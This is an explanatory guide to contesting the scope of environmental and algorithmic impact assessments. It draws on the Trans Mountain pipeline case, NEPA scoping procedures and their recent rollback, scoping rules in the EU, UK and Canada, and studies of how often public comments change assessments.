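# How Affected People Can Contest the Scope of a Risk Assessment

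## What the scope of a risk assessment is and how to tell whether it was widened

A risk assessment is a study of the harm that an activity may do, usually made to help someone decide whether the activity goes ahead and on what terms. Its scope is what it covers. The scope is set early, in a stage called scoping, usually by the proponent (the company or public body that wants the activity to go ahead) or its regulator. Affected parties, meaning the people and groups who may bear the consequences without controlling the activity, often join the process later and find that the scope already excludes what worries them most.

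A Canadian oil terminal shows how much the scope of an assessment can matter. In December 2013, Trans Mountain applied to expand its pipeline from Edmonton, Alberta, to a marine terminal in Burnaby, on the Pacific coast. The expansion would raise capacity from 300,000 to 890,000 barrels a day and the number of tankers loading at the terminal from about five a month to about 34. In April 2014, the National Energy Board, then the federal pipeline regulator, defined the project it would examine under Canada's environmental assessment statute. The definition included the pipeline, the tanks and the dock, but not the ships.

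The Board did study the tankers, but under a different statute, the one that governs pipeline permits. It found that they were likely to do significant harm to the endangered Southern resident killer whale and to Indigenous cultural practices connected with it (Federal Court of Appeal, 2018). In the same report, in May 2016, the Board concluded that the project was not likely to cause significant adverse environmental effects. The two findings are consistent only because the Board had defined the project to exclude the tankers. After the court rejected that definition, the Board repeated the assessment with the tankers included, and the National Energy Board's *Introduction and Disposition (an excerpt from the Reconsideration Report)* gives the opposite conclusion, that significant adverse effects are likely. New studies had come in by then, but the Board had already held the same view of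 the whales in 2016, so its conclusion changed because the definition of the project had changed.

### The seven parts of a scope

A scope has seven parts, and a matter can drop out through any of them.

- The activity is the set of operations under study. The Board counted the dock and left out the tankers that would load there.
- The harms are the kinds of damage that count. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, observe that conventional mapping software for land-use planning has dealt largely with scientific and technical questions, which leaves the social and economic effects of a plan out of reach.
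- The people are those whose gains and losses count. Werner Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, imagines planners who bring a new crop to a poor district of Guyana and call "the local people" its beneficiaries. They have left out everyone without the means and skills to grow it.
- The place is the area under study. The Board's environmental assessment stopped at the dock, although some 45 kilometres of the shipping route cross the asserted traditional territory of Tsleil-Waututh Nation, a First Nation of about 500 people, many of whom live across the inlet from the terminal.
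- The period is the stretch of time under study. EIANZ's *Good practice scoping in impact assessment*, guidance from the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, calls for baseline studies long enough to capture seasonal variation. A survey that ran only in summer would miss the wintering birds.
- The alternatives are the other ways of doing the thing. With the tankers inside the project, the statute would have required the Board to consider other shipping routes. As it was, the Board asked the transport ministry, which replied that it was not contemplating new lanes or speed limits to protect marine mammals, and the question seems to have gone no further.
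- The criteria are the standards for judging the results. Canada's Species at Risk Act obliges whoever assesses a project to ensure, if the project goes ahead, that there are measures to avoid or lessen harm to a listed species. The Board held that this duty did not extend to the tankers, because the tankers were not part of the project.

Four of these seven examples come from one scoping decision. When the Board left the tankers out of its definition of the activity, it also excluded the sea beyond the dock, the duty to examine other routes, and the species-protection standard. Anyone reading a draft scope should therefore check the definition of the activity most closely. They should also check which conclusions each topic can affect. The Board gave the tankers a whole chapter of its report despite leaving them out of the activity, so a topic's presence in a report is little evidence that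 it is in scope.

### Why affected people may question a scope

Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher, developed a theory of such choices in the 1980s. He calls them boundary judgements, meaning decisions, stated or not, about which facts, people and values count. Analysts have to make them before they can measure anything, so measurement cannot settle them. An acoustician can work out how loud a tanker is under water, but she cannot tell from her training whether the tanker belongs to the pipeline project, or whose loss it would be if the whales died out. On such questions, Ulrich writes, "experts and lay people meet as equals". A person affected by a plan can challenge its boundaries without being able to redo the analysis. In the crop example, a villager only has to ask who will have the means to adopt the new method, and the planners must then defend a choice they had been treating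 as a fact.

This gives affected people a right to ask for a different scope, but doesn't guarantee that they will get it. Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, denies that any method can identify the correct boundary, and leaves the choice to democratic institutions as a matter of legitimacy. The theory doesn't specify who must answer the villager, by when, or what happens if nobody does. Some scope disputes also involve technical questions. For example, whether the ships belong in the assessment depends partly on whether their noise reaches the whales' habitat, which is a matter of physics. A lay person can raise that question, but will probably need an expert to press it.

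### Three kinds of assessment

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's environmental effects, done before the project is approved. In the United States, its main document is the environmental impact statement (EIS). Scoping is a recognised stage of an EIA, though practice varies widely. In *Scoping*, Mulvihill contrasts "closed" scoping, which narrows the questions and alternatives and gives the public little say, with more open scoping. Mulvihill adds that regulators sometimes rule out the open kind beforehand by writing narrow terms of reference.

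An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured assessment of an automated system's effects on people, normally made before the system is used. One example is the questionnaire that Canadian federal departments fill in. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) compares AIAs with EIAs and points to a weakness: the developer necessarily does most or all of the documenting, and so chooses which consequences are recorded.

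A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The use and setting define much of its scope. A safety case for an AI model that only the developer's staff can use therefore gives no grounds for confidence once the public has access to the same model.

### Contesting a scope, a finding or a decision

People who oppose a project tend to attack everything about it at once, so their objections need sorting into disputes about findings, scope and the decision. In the Trans Mountain case, whether tanker noise harms the whales is a question about a finding, whether that harm counts in the verdict on the project is about scope, and whether the pipeline's benefits justify the harm is about the decision.

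People who contest the scope of an assessment can get it widened and still not get the recommendation they want. By 2019 the scope included the ships, and the Board saw no serious controversy over the finding that the shipping was likely to cause significant harm. It still recommended approving the pipeline because it judged the benefits to be considerable, and it accepted that reasonable people would disagree with the balance it struck.

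When an assessor includes a matter but analyses it badly, it is more helpful to treat the dispute as one about the finding than about the scope. The line is blurry, and Ulrich counts such cases as exclusions because nobody has properly taken the matter into account, even if the table of contents lists it. That is fair as philosophy, but in practice it would turn every complaint about weak analysis into a complaint about scope, and nobody could then count how often scopes change.

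### Four questions that test for widening

Widening means adding to an assessment, at an affected party's instance, a matter that was outside its scope, and then analysing it. A widening is consequential if it goes on to change the findings, the conditions or the decision. The test has four questions:

1. Was the matter outside the draft or adopted scope?
2. Did an affected party ask for it?
3. Did the assessor then analyse it?
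4. Did the analysis change the findings, the conditions or the decision?

To show that a matter was originally outside the scope, one needs a dated document, preferably a draft or adopted scope to compare with the final assessment. Without it, an agency can take credit for adding something it had always meant to cover. Even with documents, one has to read closely. In July 2013 the Board published a list of issues that included the effects of marine shipping, but the scoping decision eight months later left tankers out of the environmental assessment. A hasty reader of the list might conclude that tankers were in scope from the start.

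The other questions are fairly easy to answer for Trans Mountain. Tsleil-Waututh Nation challenged the exclusion, and two conservation groups later adopted its argument. In its second assessment, the Board analysed the tankers as part of the project. It reversed its central finding, replaced some of the conditions it had proposed for the pipeline and made 16 recommendations to the federal cabinet, on subjects such as underwater noise and oil-spill response. A cabinet order in the Canada Gazette's *Orders in Council* (2019) repeats the new finding. So the widening was consequential, even though the Board still recommended the pipeline.

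Cases that fail the last question are also worth recording. An assessor may study a matter in good faith at someone's request and find no reason to change anything. The scope was still widened, unlike in a refusal, where the matter is never analyzed.

It is harder to show that a request caused a change in scope than to show that the change came after it. The change may have resulted from a new regulation, or the proponent may have already changed the plan. Few disputes document the cause as clearly as Trans Mountain, where, after the court's ruling, the cabinet directed the Board to take the tankers into account.

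Counting comments or meetings does not answer any of the four questions. The Federal Court of Appeal recorded that the Board admitted 400 intervenors and 1,250 commentators to its first hearing, but the project as defined for that hearing did not include the tankers. The second hearing had a wider scope, which included the tankers, even though it had only 118 intervenors.

Counting meetings is no better as a way to tell whether the scope was widened. Federal officials met the Squamish Nation, another of the First Nations that went to court, in September and November 2015. According to the court, the meetings of that period left no room for substantive discussion of a group's rights or the project's impact on those rights. In the second hearing, according to the National Energy Board, many participants filed material on subjects outside the new, narrower terms of reference. The Board disregarded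 this material and regretted the complexity it added, but each of those filings would have raised a count of public participation.

### Five features for comparing mechanisms

The four questions measure results. To explain why one mechanism gets results and another does not, we need to look at how each one works. As a starting definition, *Access to Environmental Justice in Canadian environmental impact assessment* proposes that people who bear a disproportionate share of the harm should be able to enter legal and regulatory processes and have their concerns heard and addressed. Five features may affect whether that happens, but they are not proven causes, and a single case like Trans Mountain cannot separate their effects.

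Affected people need to learn of a proposed scope early, while the assessor can still easily change it, because poor scoping compromises the later steps, as Mulvihill warns. Before the second Trans Mountain hearing, the Board asked for public comments on the scope and the list of issues, but the cabinet had already set the main boundary.

People need access to information because they cannot ask for something to be included in an assessment if they cannot know about it. This is a severe obstacle with automated systems because, according to Metcalf and colleagues, developers have close to a monopoly on knowledge of how their systems work. Developers also have a reason not to look too closely, since they may be liable for failing to act on dangers they know of or could foresee.

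Turning an objection into evidence takes money and expertise. For the first hearing, Tsleil-Waututh asked for $766,047 in participant funding and received $40,000, about 5 per cent of the request, plus travel costs for two members. The Squamish Nation asked for $293,350 and received $44,720. For the second hearing, the Board offered almost $5 million to 69 recipients, an average of roughly $72,000 each. That money came after the court had settled the argument over the tankers, so it paid for analysis within the new scope but did not help to win the change in scope.

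A duty to respond is an obligation to answer each request to change the scope with a decision and reasons. The Board's scoping decision gave no reason for leaving out the tankers. The closest it came to giving a reason was two years later, when it noted in its final report that it did not regulate shipping. The Federal Court of Appeal readily rejected this reason because nobody could point to any authority that limited a project to activities under the assessor's control. If the Board had owed Tsleil-Waututh a reasoned answer in 2014, this weakness might have come to light before the hearing.

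The last feature is a reviewer independent of the proponent. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator left alone with a developer drifts towards the developer's priorities, and that the public must be able to hold the regulator to account, as it does through the courts in environmental cases. Independence from the proponent seems to be only a minimum. The National Energy Board was separate from Trans Mountain but still ended its assessment at the dock, and a different body had to overrule it. Affected people must also be able to reach the reviewer, which in a court means having standing, the right to bring a challenge. Challenges over harms from algorithms often fail at this stage. The US courts that Metcalf and colleagues examined frequently did not recognise such harms as injuries on which anyone could sue.

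## Running and using a public scoping consultation

In a scoping consultation, an assessor publishes what it plans to study before the work starts and asks outsiders what is missing. This is the cheapest time for affected people to contest the scope, because they do not need a lawyer and nobody has yet paid for an analysis that would have to be redone.

The United States has the longest record of public scoping. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement (EIS) for major actions that would significantly affect the environment. The agency in charge of the EIS is called the lead agency. At first, agencies often settled the scope in private. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, issued rules that opened scoping to the public, and in 1981 it published advice on doing it well.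 It has since withdrawn both, so much of what follows is now optional for US agencies. The advice is still useful to anyone who runs a consultation or responds to one.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Scoping Guidance* (1981) draws on a survey of federal agencies, a contractor's study of their techniques, a two-day workshop in Atlanta and meetings in all ten federal regions. It summarizes practitioners' experience, mostly from the agencies' side, and contains no figures on how often any technique worked.

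### The US procedure, step by step

The procedure starts with a notice of intent, an announcement in the Federal Register (the government's daily gazette) that an agency will prepare an EIS. The Council thought the Register was a fair way to reach organisations the agency had not heard of, but of little use for reaching the neighbours of a particular site. To reach neighbours, it recommended notices in local papers and an individual letter to every landowner next to the site. One agency relied on press releases and contacted nobody directly, because its staff feared being accused of favouritism if they missed someone. Many people heard too late and asked for extra meetings, which cost money and delayed the process.

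The Council advised agencies to prepare a packet for readers of the notice to respond to, with a description of the proposal, maps, and a first list of impacts and alternatives. The packet should also state the proposal's goals, because people who don't know what a road is for can't easily suggest alternatives to it. An agency needs a coherent proposal to show before it starts, but if it waits too long, it may have made the main choices by the time anyone comments.

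Next come meetings, letters or both. The 1978 rules encouraged meetings without requiring them. The Council preferred small, informal ones, because large ones tended to produce speeches. It described a format used by the Army Corps of Engineers, among others:

1. Staff send out the packet beforehand and hand each person a number at the door.
2. They present the proposal and take questions.
3. If more than 15 or 20 people have come, they use the numbers to split the room into groups of eight to ten.
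4. Each group chooses its own leader and lists the impacts and alternatives it wants in the EIS. An agency employee writes the list on a wall pad where everyone can see it, but does not lead.
5. The group ranks its list, and the whole meeting combines the lists.

The ranking deserves more suspicion than the rest. Some agencies let each group report only its top few issues, and the Council warned that this would leave out issues of moderate concern to many people. It wanted groups to report every issue, marked high, medium or low. Ranking puts a small minority at an even greater disadvantage. If a project would ruin six households, their problem may well rank last in a room of eighty people worried about traffic.

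Agencies admitted to the Council that "letters instead of meetings seem to get disregarded easier". The Council's remedy was a post-scoping document, sent to everyone who had commented, that lists the impacts and alternatives the agency has chosen to analyse. Several agencies routinely sent one, though no rule required it.

One agency went further and let outsiders design alternatives. Staff planning a stretch of railway explained the engineering constraints and the criteria, such as sparing good farmland, and representatives of interested groups drew their own routes. Two participants backed routes across their own land because the overall damage looked smaller. The groups ranked their five routes, and the agency put the top two into the EIS. This seems to have widened the range of alternatives without affecting the outcome, because the applicant's own route won. The agency had also refused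 to let the participants score that route by the criteria they had applied to theirs, and the Council thought this had reduced public confidence in the agency. The Council gives neither the agency's name nor the year, so readers cannot check the account against the EIS.

Once the comments are in, the agency separates the significant issues, which it will analyse in depth, from the rest. This step can narrow the scope as well as widen it. The Council mainly wanted an adequate EIS prepared efficiently. It wanted agencies to seek agreement on which issues to give less attention, though it conceded that adding issues is always easier than removing them. The lead agency makes the decision and cannot delegate its judgement to participants, so they cannot "vote" a minor issue into a major one.

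The Council did ask that the EIS deal with every issue that participants had raised as a priority, either by analysing it or by explaining briefly why it was not significant. That comes close to a duty to respond, but the memorandum added no legal requirements to the 1978 rules, and the explanation did not have to appear until the EIS itself, when the analysis was already done.

After the scope is fixed in this way, the lead agency must still assess significant effects that come to light later. But the Council warned that anyone who held back an issue they could have raised during scoping would have a hard time prevailing afterwards.

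### How to write a scope request

The Council named three common faults in public comments: they are only negative, they are too broad, or they name no impact.

Its case against negative comments is the weakest of the three. It argued that an agency that is heavily criticized before it can define its proposal will be reluctant to consult so early again, so commenters should tone down their criticism in their own interest. Perhaps they should, but any early consultation that results may benefit other people on other projects. A better reason for opponents to do more than oppose is that "Do not build it" is an argument about the decision and gives the people drafting a scope nothing to add.

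The other two faults directly harm the person commenting. The Council's example of a comment that is too broad is "cultural impacts". The staff preparing the EIS have to guess what the writer meant, and may guess wrong. Its example of a comment without an impact is "oil and gas development", which has many effects, so the staff can't tell which of them to study.

An invented case shows the repair. Suppose a company applies to a federal land agency to dig a gravel quarry beside a village. The agency's first list of issues covers dust, noise, traffic and wildlife. A resident writes: "This quarry will destroy our way of life, and our water is at risk." Here is the same worry as a scope request:

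> Please add to the EIS the effect of quarry pumping on household wells in Mill Lane. The pit will be 70 feet deep, and county records show that our wells are 40 to 60 feet deep. The company will have to pump water out to keep the pit dry, which may lower the groundwater around it. Thirty-one households, about 80 people, have no other supply, and four of our wells failed in the dry summer of 2021. We ask for a pumping test and an estimate of how far the water level would fall at the nearest wells in a dry year, both while the quarry operates and for ten years after it closes. Please treat the loss of any household's supply as a significant effect, and compare the proposed pit with a shallower one that stays above the groundwater. If you decide to leave any of this out, we ask for the reason in writing before the analysis begins.

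The omitted effect is now stated as wells running dry, instead of as a topic ("water") or a cause ("the quarry"). The causal path (deep pit, pumping, falling groundwater) lets a hydrologist see within a minute whether the worry is plausible, and ties the harm to this project rather than to drought in general. The request includes how many people are exposed and why they can't simply switch supply. The evidence doesn't prove that the wells will fail, but it only has to show that the question deserves a study.

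Commenters are most often vague about the study itself, where an agency can narrow a scope it has already widened. An agency could add "groundwater" to its list and then examine only a wet year, inside the quarry fence, up to the day of closure. By naming the place, the dry year and the period after closure, the residents make such omissions visible. Their sentence on significance does the same for the criteria.

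A lay person can do most of this. The county holds the well records, and the neighbours remember 2021. But the pit's depth has to come from the company, and if the information packet omits it, the residents should request it first. They may also need a hydrologist later to judge whether the agency's pumping test was fair. A well-made request only improves the odds of changing the assessment, and how often comments do change one is a separate, empirical question.

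### Who sets the scope in the EU, the UK and Canada

Under the European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, as amended in 2014, the developer writes the assessment report. The developer may first ask the authority that will decide on the project for a scoping opinion, which sets out what the report must cover and in how much detail. Member states can make the opinion compulsory. Where they have not, a developer that doesn't ask for one chooses the initial scope itself, subject to the directive's list of required contents.

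The authority must consult environmental, local and regional bodies before it gives its scoping opinion, but the directive does not require it to consult the public. The directive guarantees the public at least 30 days to comment once the finished report is published. National law may allow people to comment earlier, but under the directive alone the Mill Lane residents would first see the scope in a completed study that leaves out their wells. The developer must base its report on the opinion, though the authority can still demand further information if it needs it to reach a conclusion.

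UK practice has kept this model. Under the 2017 regulations for ordinary planning applications in England, the local planning authority must consult a set list of official bodies and give its scoping opinion within five weeks, unless the developer agrees to longer. The public can inspect the opinion. A resident who hears of the request in time can write in, but the authority does not have to reply. Her best route may be to persuade one of the official consultees to raise her point.

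Canada consults the public earlier. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 replaced the statute under which the National Energy Board had left the Trans Mountain tankers out of its assessment. As enacted, it requires an initial planning phase of up to 180 days. The proponent files an initial description of the project, and a federal agency invites public comment on it. The agency then publishes a summary of the issues it considers relevant, including those raised by the public and by Indigenous groups, and the proponent must state how it intends to address them. If the agency decides that the project needs an assessment, it issues project-specific guidelines listing the information and studies it requires. The proponent must supply these before the assessment can proceed, so the guidelines bind it more tightly than a European scoping opinion would.

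Canada is also the only one of the three whose scoping rules include something like a duty to respond. But the agency chooses which issues go into the summary, and the proponent answers them. A group whose issue the agency judges irrelevant gets no answer from either under these provisions.

### What remains of the US procedure

The 1978 rules rested on an order that President Carter issued in 1977. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality concluded that without it, the Council had no authority to bind other agencies, and removed all its NEPA rules through an interim rule of February 25, 2025, which took effect that April. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final on January 8, 2026, without changes. The Council had received about 108,000 submissions, about 90,000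 of them form letters. These could have had little influence on the decision, because the Council held that it had no choice.

Each agency now has its own procedures. In April 2025 the Council offered them a template. According to Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (Harvard EELP), the template recommended against putting draft environmental documents out for comment. Seven federal bodies, including the departments of the Interior, Energy, Defense and Transportation, announced new procedures on June 30, 2025. Several moved most of their rules into non-binding guidance.

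The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the federal government's land, finished its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* on February 24, 2026. They keep a few provisions in regulation and put the rest in a handbook, which the department can rewrite without public notice. The department reads the statute as requiring public comment at only one point, the notice of intent to prepare an environmental impact statement. Since a 2023 amendment, every such notice must ask the public for comment on "alternatives or impacts and on relevant information, studies, or analyses". Before then, the statute itself did not require agencies to invite public comment at any stage; the comment periods came from the Council on Environmental Quality's rules.

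An agency that does not expect significant effects, or does not know whether there will be any, may first write a shorter environmental assessment. It goes on to a notice of intent and an environmental impact statement (EIS) only if it then expects significant effects. Actions covered by a categorical exclusion, which applies to a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, skip both the assessment and the EIS.

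| Stage | Before 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of intent to prepare an EIS | Agency had to invite comment | Agency must invite comment, by statute |
| Scoping meetings, information packet, post-scoping document | Optional | Optional |
| Draft EIS | Agency had to invite comment | Agency's discretion, except where another statute requires comment |
| Environmental assessment | Mostly the agency's discretion; the Forest Service had to invite comment | Agency's discretion |
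| Categorical exclusion | Forest Service had to invite comment | Agency's discretion |

The main loss is the guaranteed public comment period on the draft EIS, which lasted at least 45 days, according to EPA's *How Citizens can Comment and Participate in the National Environmental Policy Act* (2024). Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*, a law firm's comparison from mid-2025, found small differences between agencies. The Army Corps followed the Council's template closely. Energy and Transportation left all comment on drafts to their own discretion, apart from special statutory requirements for surface transportation projects. Interior provided for comments on the draft from other agencies and the applicant, but not from the public. The Forest Service entries in the table come from Mondaq's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures*,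 which adds that the department's new rules give officials flexibility in how they respond to comments on an EIS.

Interior defended the change on two grounds. First, Congress made public comment compulsory only at the notice of intent, and with good reason, because people who live on or near the land may have information that nobody else has. Second, Congress set deadlines in 2023 of two years for an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment, which compulsory comment periods could make harder to meet. Critics replied that reviews were already getting faster. The median time for an EIS fell from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 2.4 years in 2021–2024. Interior answered that the number of statements had dropped from 621 to 232 over the same periods, and that the median was still above the two-year deadline.

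Interior is right about what the statute requires, but its first argument is a poor reason for skipping the draft. Residents can supply facts at the notice stage, but they can't point out a gap in an analysis they haven't seen. They also learned from the draft what had happened to their scope requests. If an agency issues neither a post-scoping document nor a draft, they may now not learn its answer until the final EIS. Interior notes that its bureaus still invite comment voluntarily, and cites a timber project in Oregon and a road at Yellowstone, among others. These examples show that a bureau may still do so, but they are little evidence of how many do.

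A US scope request therefore has to succeed the first time. Under Interior's handbook, which follows a Supreme Court ruling of May 2025, bureaus need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. This does not rule out the Mill Lane request, because the quarry itself would drain the wells. A request to study the cement works that will buy the gravel would probably fail.

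The handbook also tells bureaus to rely on existing data, and to commission new research only if the results are essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and the cost and time are not unreasonable. The shallower pit therefore strengthens the residents' case for the pumping test, which now bears on a choice between two designs. Interior also accepts that bureaus must evaluate reasonable alternatives that the public proposes. But the company's goals help define the project's purpose, so a bureau might reject a shallow pit as unreasonable because it yields too little gravel.

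Residents also have little time to gather evidence. A 2025 law lets a sponsor halve the deadlines by paying 125 per cent of the expected cost of preparing or overseeing the document. A pumping test fits easily into a one-year review, but a full year of well readings barely does, so residents who think a project may be coming would benefit from starting to measure before the notice appears.

As of August 17, 2026, agency procedures still mostly followed the Council's template and limited the opportunities for comment, according to Harvard EELP's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements*. Guidance issued in April lets agencies create new categorical exclusions without inviting comment, which can take a whole class of projects out of scoping. In June, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed making its own draft statements optional. That month it also told its staff to limit their comments on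 other agencies' reviews to matters within its statutory authority, according to Harvard EELP's *NEPA — Environmental Protection Agency*. Residents may find it harder to get a federal agency to argue their point about scope.

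## How often public comments change an assessment

Researchers can measure the influence of public comments by the share of assessments that changed in response to at least one comment, or by the share of comments that led to a change. The first share can be high even if nearly every comment fails, because a big project may attract thousands of comments and only one has to succeed for the assessment to count as changed. Most of the evidence is about the share of assessments, but a resident deciding whether to write a letter needs to know how often individual comments succeed.

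### Changes that agencies credit to comments

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 environmental impact statements by US federal agencies, spanning 22 years. They looked at whether each agency had changed the alternatives, its preferred alternative or the measures to reduce harm, and whether it gave public comments as the reason.

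| Change | EISs with the change | Agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives modified | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Mitigation modified | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| New preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

In the paper's headline result, comments led to substantive changes in 62 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to reconcile with the table, where 69 of 108 is already 64 per cent. The abstract also puts new preferred alternatives at 11 per cent, although 21 of 104 is 20 per cent. Different definitions or denominators could explain both gaps, but the raw counts are safer to quote.

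A bigger problem is that the study relies on agencies' own explanations of why they made changes. An agency that credits the public looks responsive, which may help it if someone sues. In the study, comments explain every change to mitigation, which is a little suspicious because agencies change their plans for many other reasons. *What are the Differences between a Final Environment Impact Statement* (2008), a guidance document on US practice, gives as reasons reviews by the agency's own staff, reviews by other agencies, and studies finished after the draft. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) describes how environmental review brings scientists who care about fish into an agency's internal debates. If a staff biologist and a fishing club both object to the design of a dam, the agency can credit the club for a change that the biologist had already secured.

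Four of the researchers, including Stava and Emerson, wrote in an Arizona newspaper that the public's proposals had substantively changed almost two in three of the projects. The counts cannot prove that much, but they are good evidence against the claim the researchers had set out to test, that public comment wastes time and changes nothing. Even if half the statements that credited comments with modifying the alternatives did so only out of courtesy, comments would still have changed the alternatives in about a third of all the statements.

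The figures are weaker evidence of changes in scope, because an agency can add a noise barrier without widening the scope if the assessment already covered noise. The counts also don't separate scoping comments from comments on the draft, or residents' comments from those of companies and interest groups. They come from years when agencies had to invite comment on drafts. Many no longer have to, so any influence that came through drafts may shrink.

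### Comparing drafts with final statements

Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, compared draft and final statements and found almost no sign that comments had changed the text. They identified 47 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and obtained the draft, the comments and the final statement for 27 of them. They trained a neural network to sort sentences into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change. If agencies had worked the comments into the main text, the final statement should have given more space to the topics that commenters stressed. The comments stressed different topics from the drafts, but no topic's share of the text changed significantly between draft and final.

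This is compatible with Stava and colleagues' findings, because an agency can move a road away from a farm without writing more about farming. Ulibarri and colleagues note that an agency could even reverse a finding in the same number of words, though they saw no substantial reversals in the cases they read by hand. The measure is also coarse. The median final statement had 520 pages, so five new pages on household wells would barely change the result.

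The main limitation for scope is that scoping happens before the draft. If residents got their wells included during scoping, comparing the draft with the final statement will show no change. The researchers acknowledge this and say that records of the scoping phase are hard to obtain. They also cite a study by Eckerd (2014) that did look at individual comments. It found that more than half received only minimal acknowledgement in the final statement, and up to 80 per cent did at some agencies.

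### Whose requests changed the scope of a Minnesota mine

Neumann's 2009 student thesis, *NEPA and the Dynamics of Public Participation in the Environmental Review Process*, which is still marked as a draft, covers the 2005 scoping of NorthMet, a proposed copper and nickel mine in Minnesota. Neumann counted requests rather than assessments. About thirty participants raised 132 issues, and the lead agencies stated in published responses whether each one changed the scope. Neumann expected officials from other government agencies to have the most success in changing the scope.

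| Who raised the issue | Issues | Changed the scope |
|---|---|---|
| One government agency | 33 | 7 (21%) |
| One interest group | 39 | 15 (38%) |
| One individual | 21 | 2 (10%) |
| Two commenters | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Three or more commenters | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 132 | 40 (30%) |

Insiders did not dominate, but lay people acting alone did worst. Among commenters who were the only ones to raise an issue, organised groups did best. Neumann suggests that the groups may have written better comments because they had experience and resources, or that the lead agencies may have been trying to avoid lawsuits. The numbers are too small to rank the commenters with any confidence. Two more successes would have doubled the individuals' rate, and the gap between interest groups and government agencies could easily be due to chance.

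Issues raised by three or more commenters changed the scope much more often, but a second commenter made no visible difference. Who the commenters are may also matter. Seven of the eight issues raised by an agency, an interest group and an individual changed the scope, compared with five of the other twelve issues that had at least three commenters. A resident might therefore improve her chances by persuading a local group and a government agency to raise the same issue. However, the most obvious omissions may have attracted the most commenters, and the lead agencies might have fixed them after a single letter.

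The thesis measures additions to the scope as reported by the lead agencies. It doesn't establish whether the agencies then studied each addition properly or whether the results affected the decision. The 30 per cent success rate also comes from one contested mine, with a small group of mostly critical and apparently skilled participants, so it is a poor basis for predicting success rates elsewhere.

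### What the people who run scoping report

Slotterback and Sloper (2008), in *Scoping in Environmental Review for Transportation Projects*, surveyed staff in US state transport departments in 2007 and got answers from 46 of the 50 states. Of these departments, 45 involved other government agencies in scoping and 41 involved the public. They reported these effects:

| What involvement affected | Other agencies (of 45 departments) | The public (of 41 departments) |
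|---|---|---|
| Choice of alternatives to study | 45 | 34 |
| Main impacts to study | 39 | 31 |
| Mitigation | 36 | 24 |
| Tools or methods of the study | 19 | 7 |

These are the opinions of people describing their own work, and a department could report an effect without saying how often it occurred. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the public has the least effect on methods, where an agency can most easily weaken a study it has agreed to do. Unequal access probably explains part of the gap. Thirty departments let other agencies comment on a draft scoping document, but only 14 let the public do so. Open houses, the most common way to involve the public, are better for telling people about a project than for changing its scope.

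In the UK, practitioners mostly kept the public out of scoping. *Scoping in environmental impact assessment* (Snell and Cowell, 2006) drew on eight interviews and 19 questionnaires, covering 18 environmental consultants and nine local planning officers. None considered public consultation important at the scoping stage, and most thought it neither desirable nor practical. The sample was small, and only 26 per cent of those sent the questionnaire replied. But an earlier survey by Becker and Wood (2003), which Snell and Cowell cite, had similar results. Only 15 per cent of planning authorities and a third of consultancies reported consulting the public during scoping, and the consultation rarely had a substantial effect.

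The practitioners gave three main reasons for not consulting the public early. The first was that the design might still change. But they wanted to consult official bodies at that same stage, and residents need to comment while the design can still change. The practitioners also feared delay and opposition. One planning officer said that early consultation "almost generates anxiety which doesn't need to be generated". This is probably true of some projects, but consulting later puts the developer's timetable ahead of people who may have good reason to be anxious.

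The third reason was that lay people would misunderstand scoping and use it to object to the project. Officials were also confused about scoping. When one planning officer told his boss that he had to produce a scoping opinion, the boss asked what one looked like. Snell and Cowell approached six regional offices of two official bodies that advise on scoping, and five declined to take part, saying they lacked the expertise.

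Fear of lawsuits made these scopes longer. One consultant sent a local authority a table of issues to include and exclude. The authority moved every tick from "out" to "in" and returned the table as its formal opinion. Snell and Cowell found that this caution mostly produced standard lists of topics, such as noise, air quality and landscape, while indirect and cumulative effects got little attention. A resident with an unusual worry may therefore gain nothing from a longer scope.

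Borioni, Gallardo and Sánchez (2017), in *Advancing scoping practice in environmental impact assessment*, found a similar pattern in Brazil. They reviewed the files of ten projects, selected from 317 that the federal environmental agency, Ibama, had approved. They scored each project's terms of reference (the instructions for the assessment) on eight points, according to whether the text was specific to that project or could have applied to any. Borioni, who worked at Ibama, also interviewed 12 senior staff there.

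Other government agencies took part in scoping, but the public did not. The terms of reference called for long descriptions of existing conditions and focused too little on the effects that mattered. Poor scoping caused delays later, and conflict still arose when the public finally had its say. This weakens the British argument that leaving the public out saves time, although ten deliberately chosen projects can't show that including the public would have been faster.

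### How to trace one request

None of these studies follows a request from a resident's letter to the decision. Anyone with the documents can do this for a single case and then check the result against the four-question test for widening.

1. Start with the original letter and its date, and split it into separate requests. Do not rely on someone else's summary. In an example from *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), experts and a language-model tool picked out different sentences from the same letter about a federal solar energy plan.
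2. Find the last description of the scope from before the letter. This may be a draft scope, a notice of intent or the contract with the consultants. Check the company's application as well.
3. Compare it with the final scope and copy out any reason for the change or refusal. A scoping report may not be enough. The *Long Island Offshore Wind Project Scoping Report* (2006) states that it draws no conclusions about the scope of the EIS.
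4. Read the analysis and note the place, period, method and data. Check whether it answers the question in the letter or only mentions the subject.
5. Compare the findings, the conditions and the decision with earlier versions, and look for a passage that relies on the new analysis.
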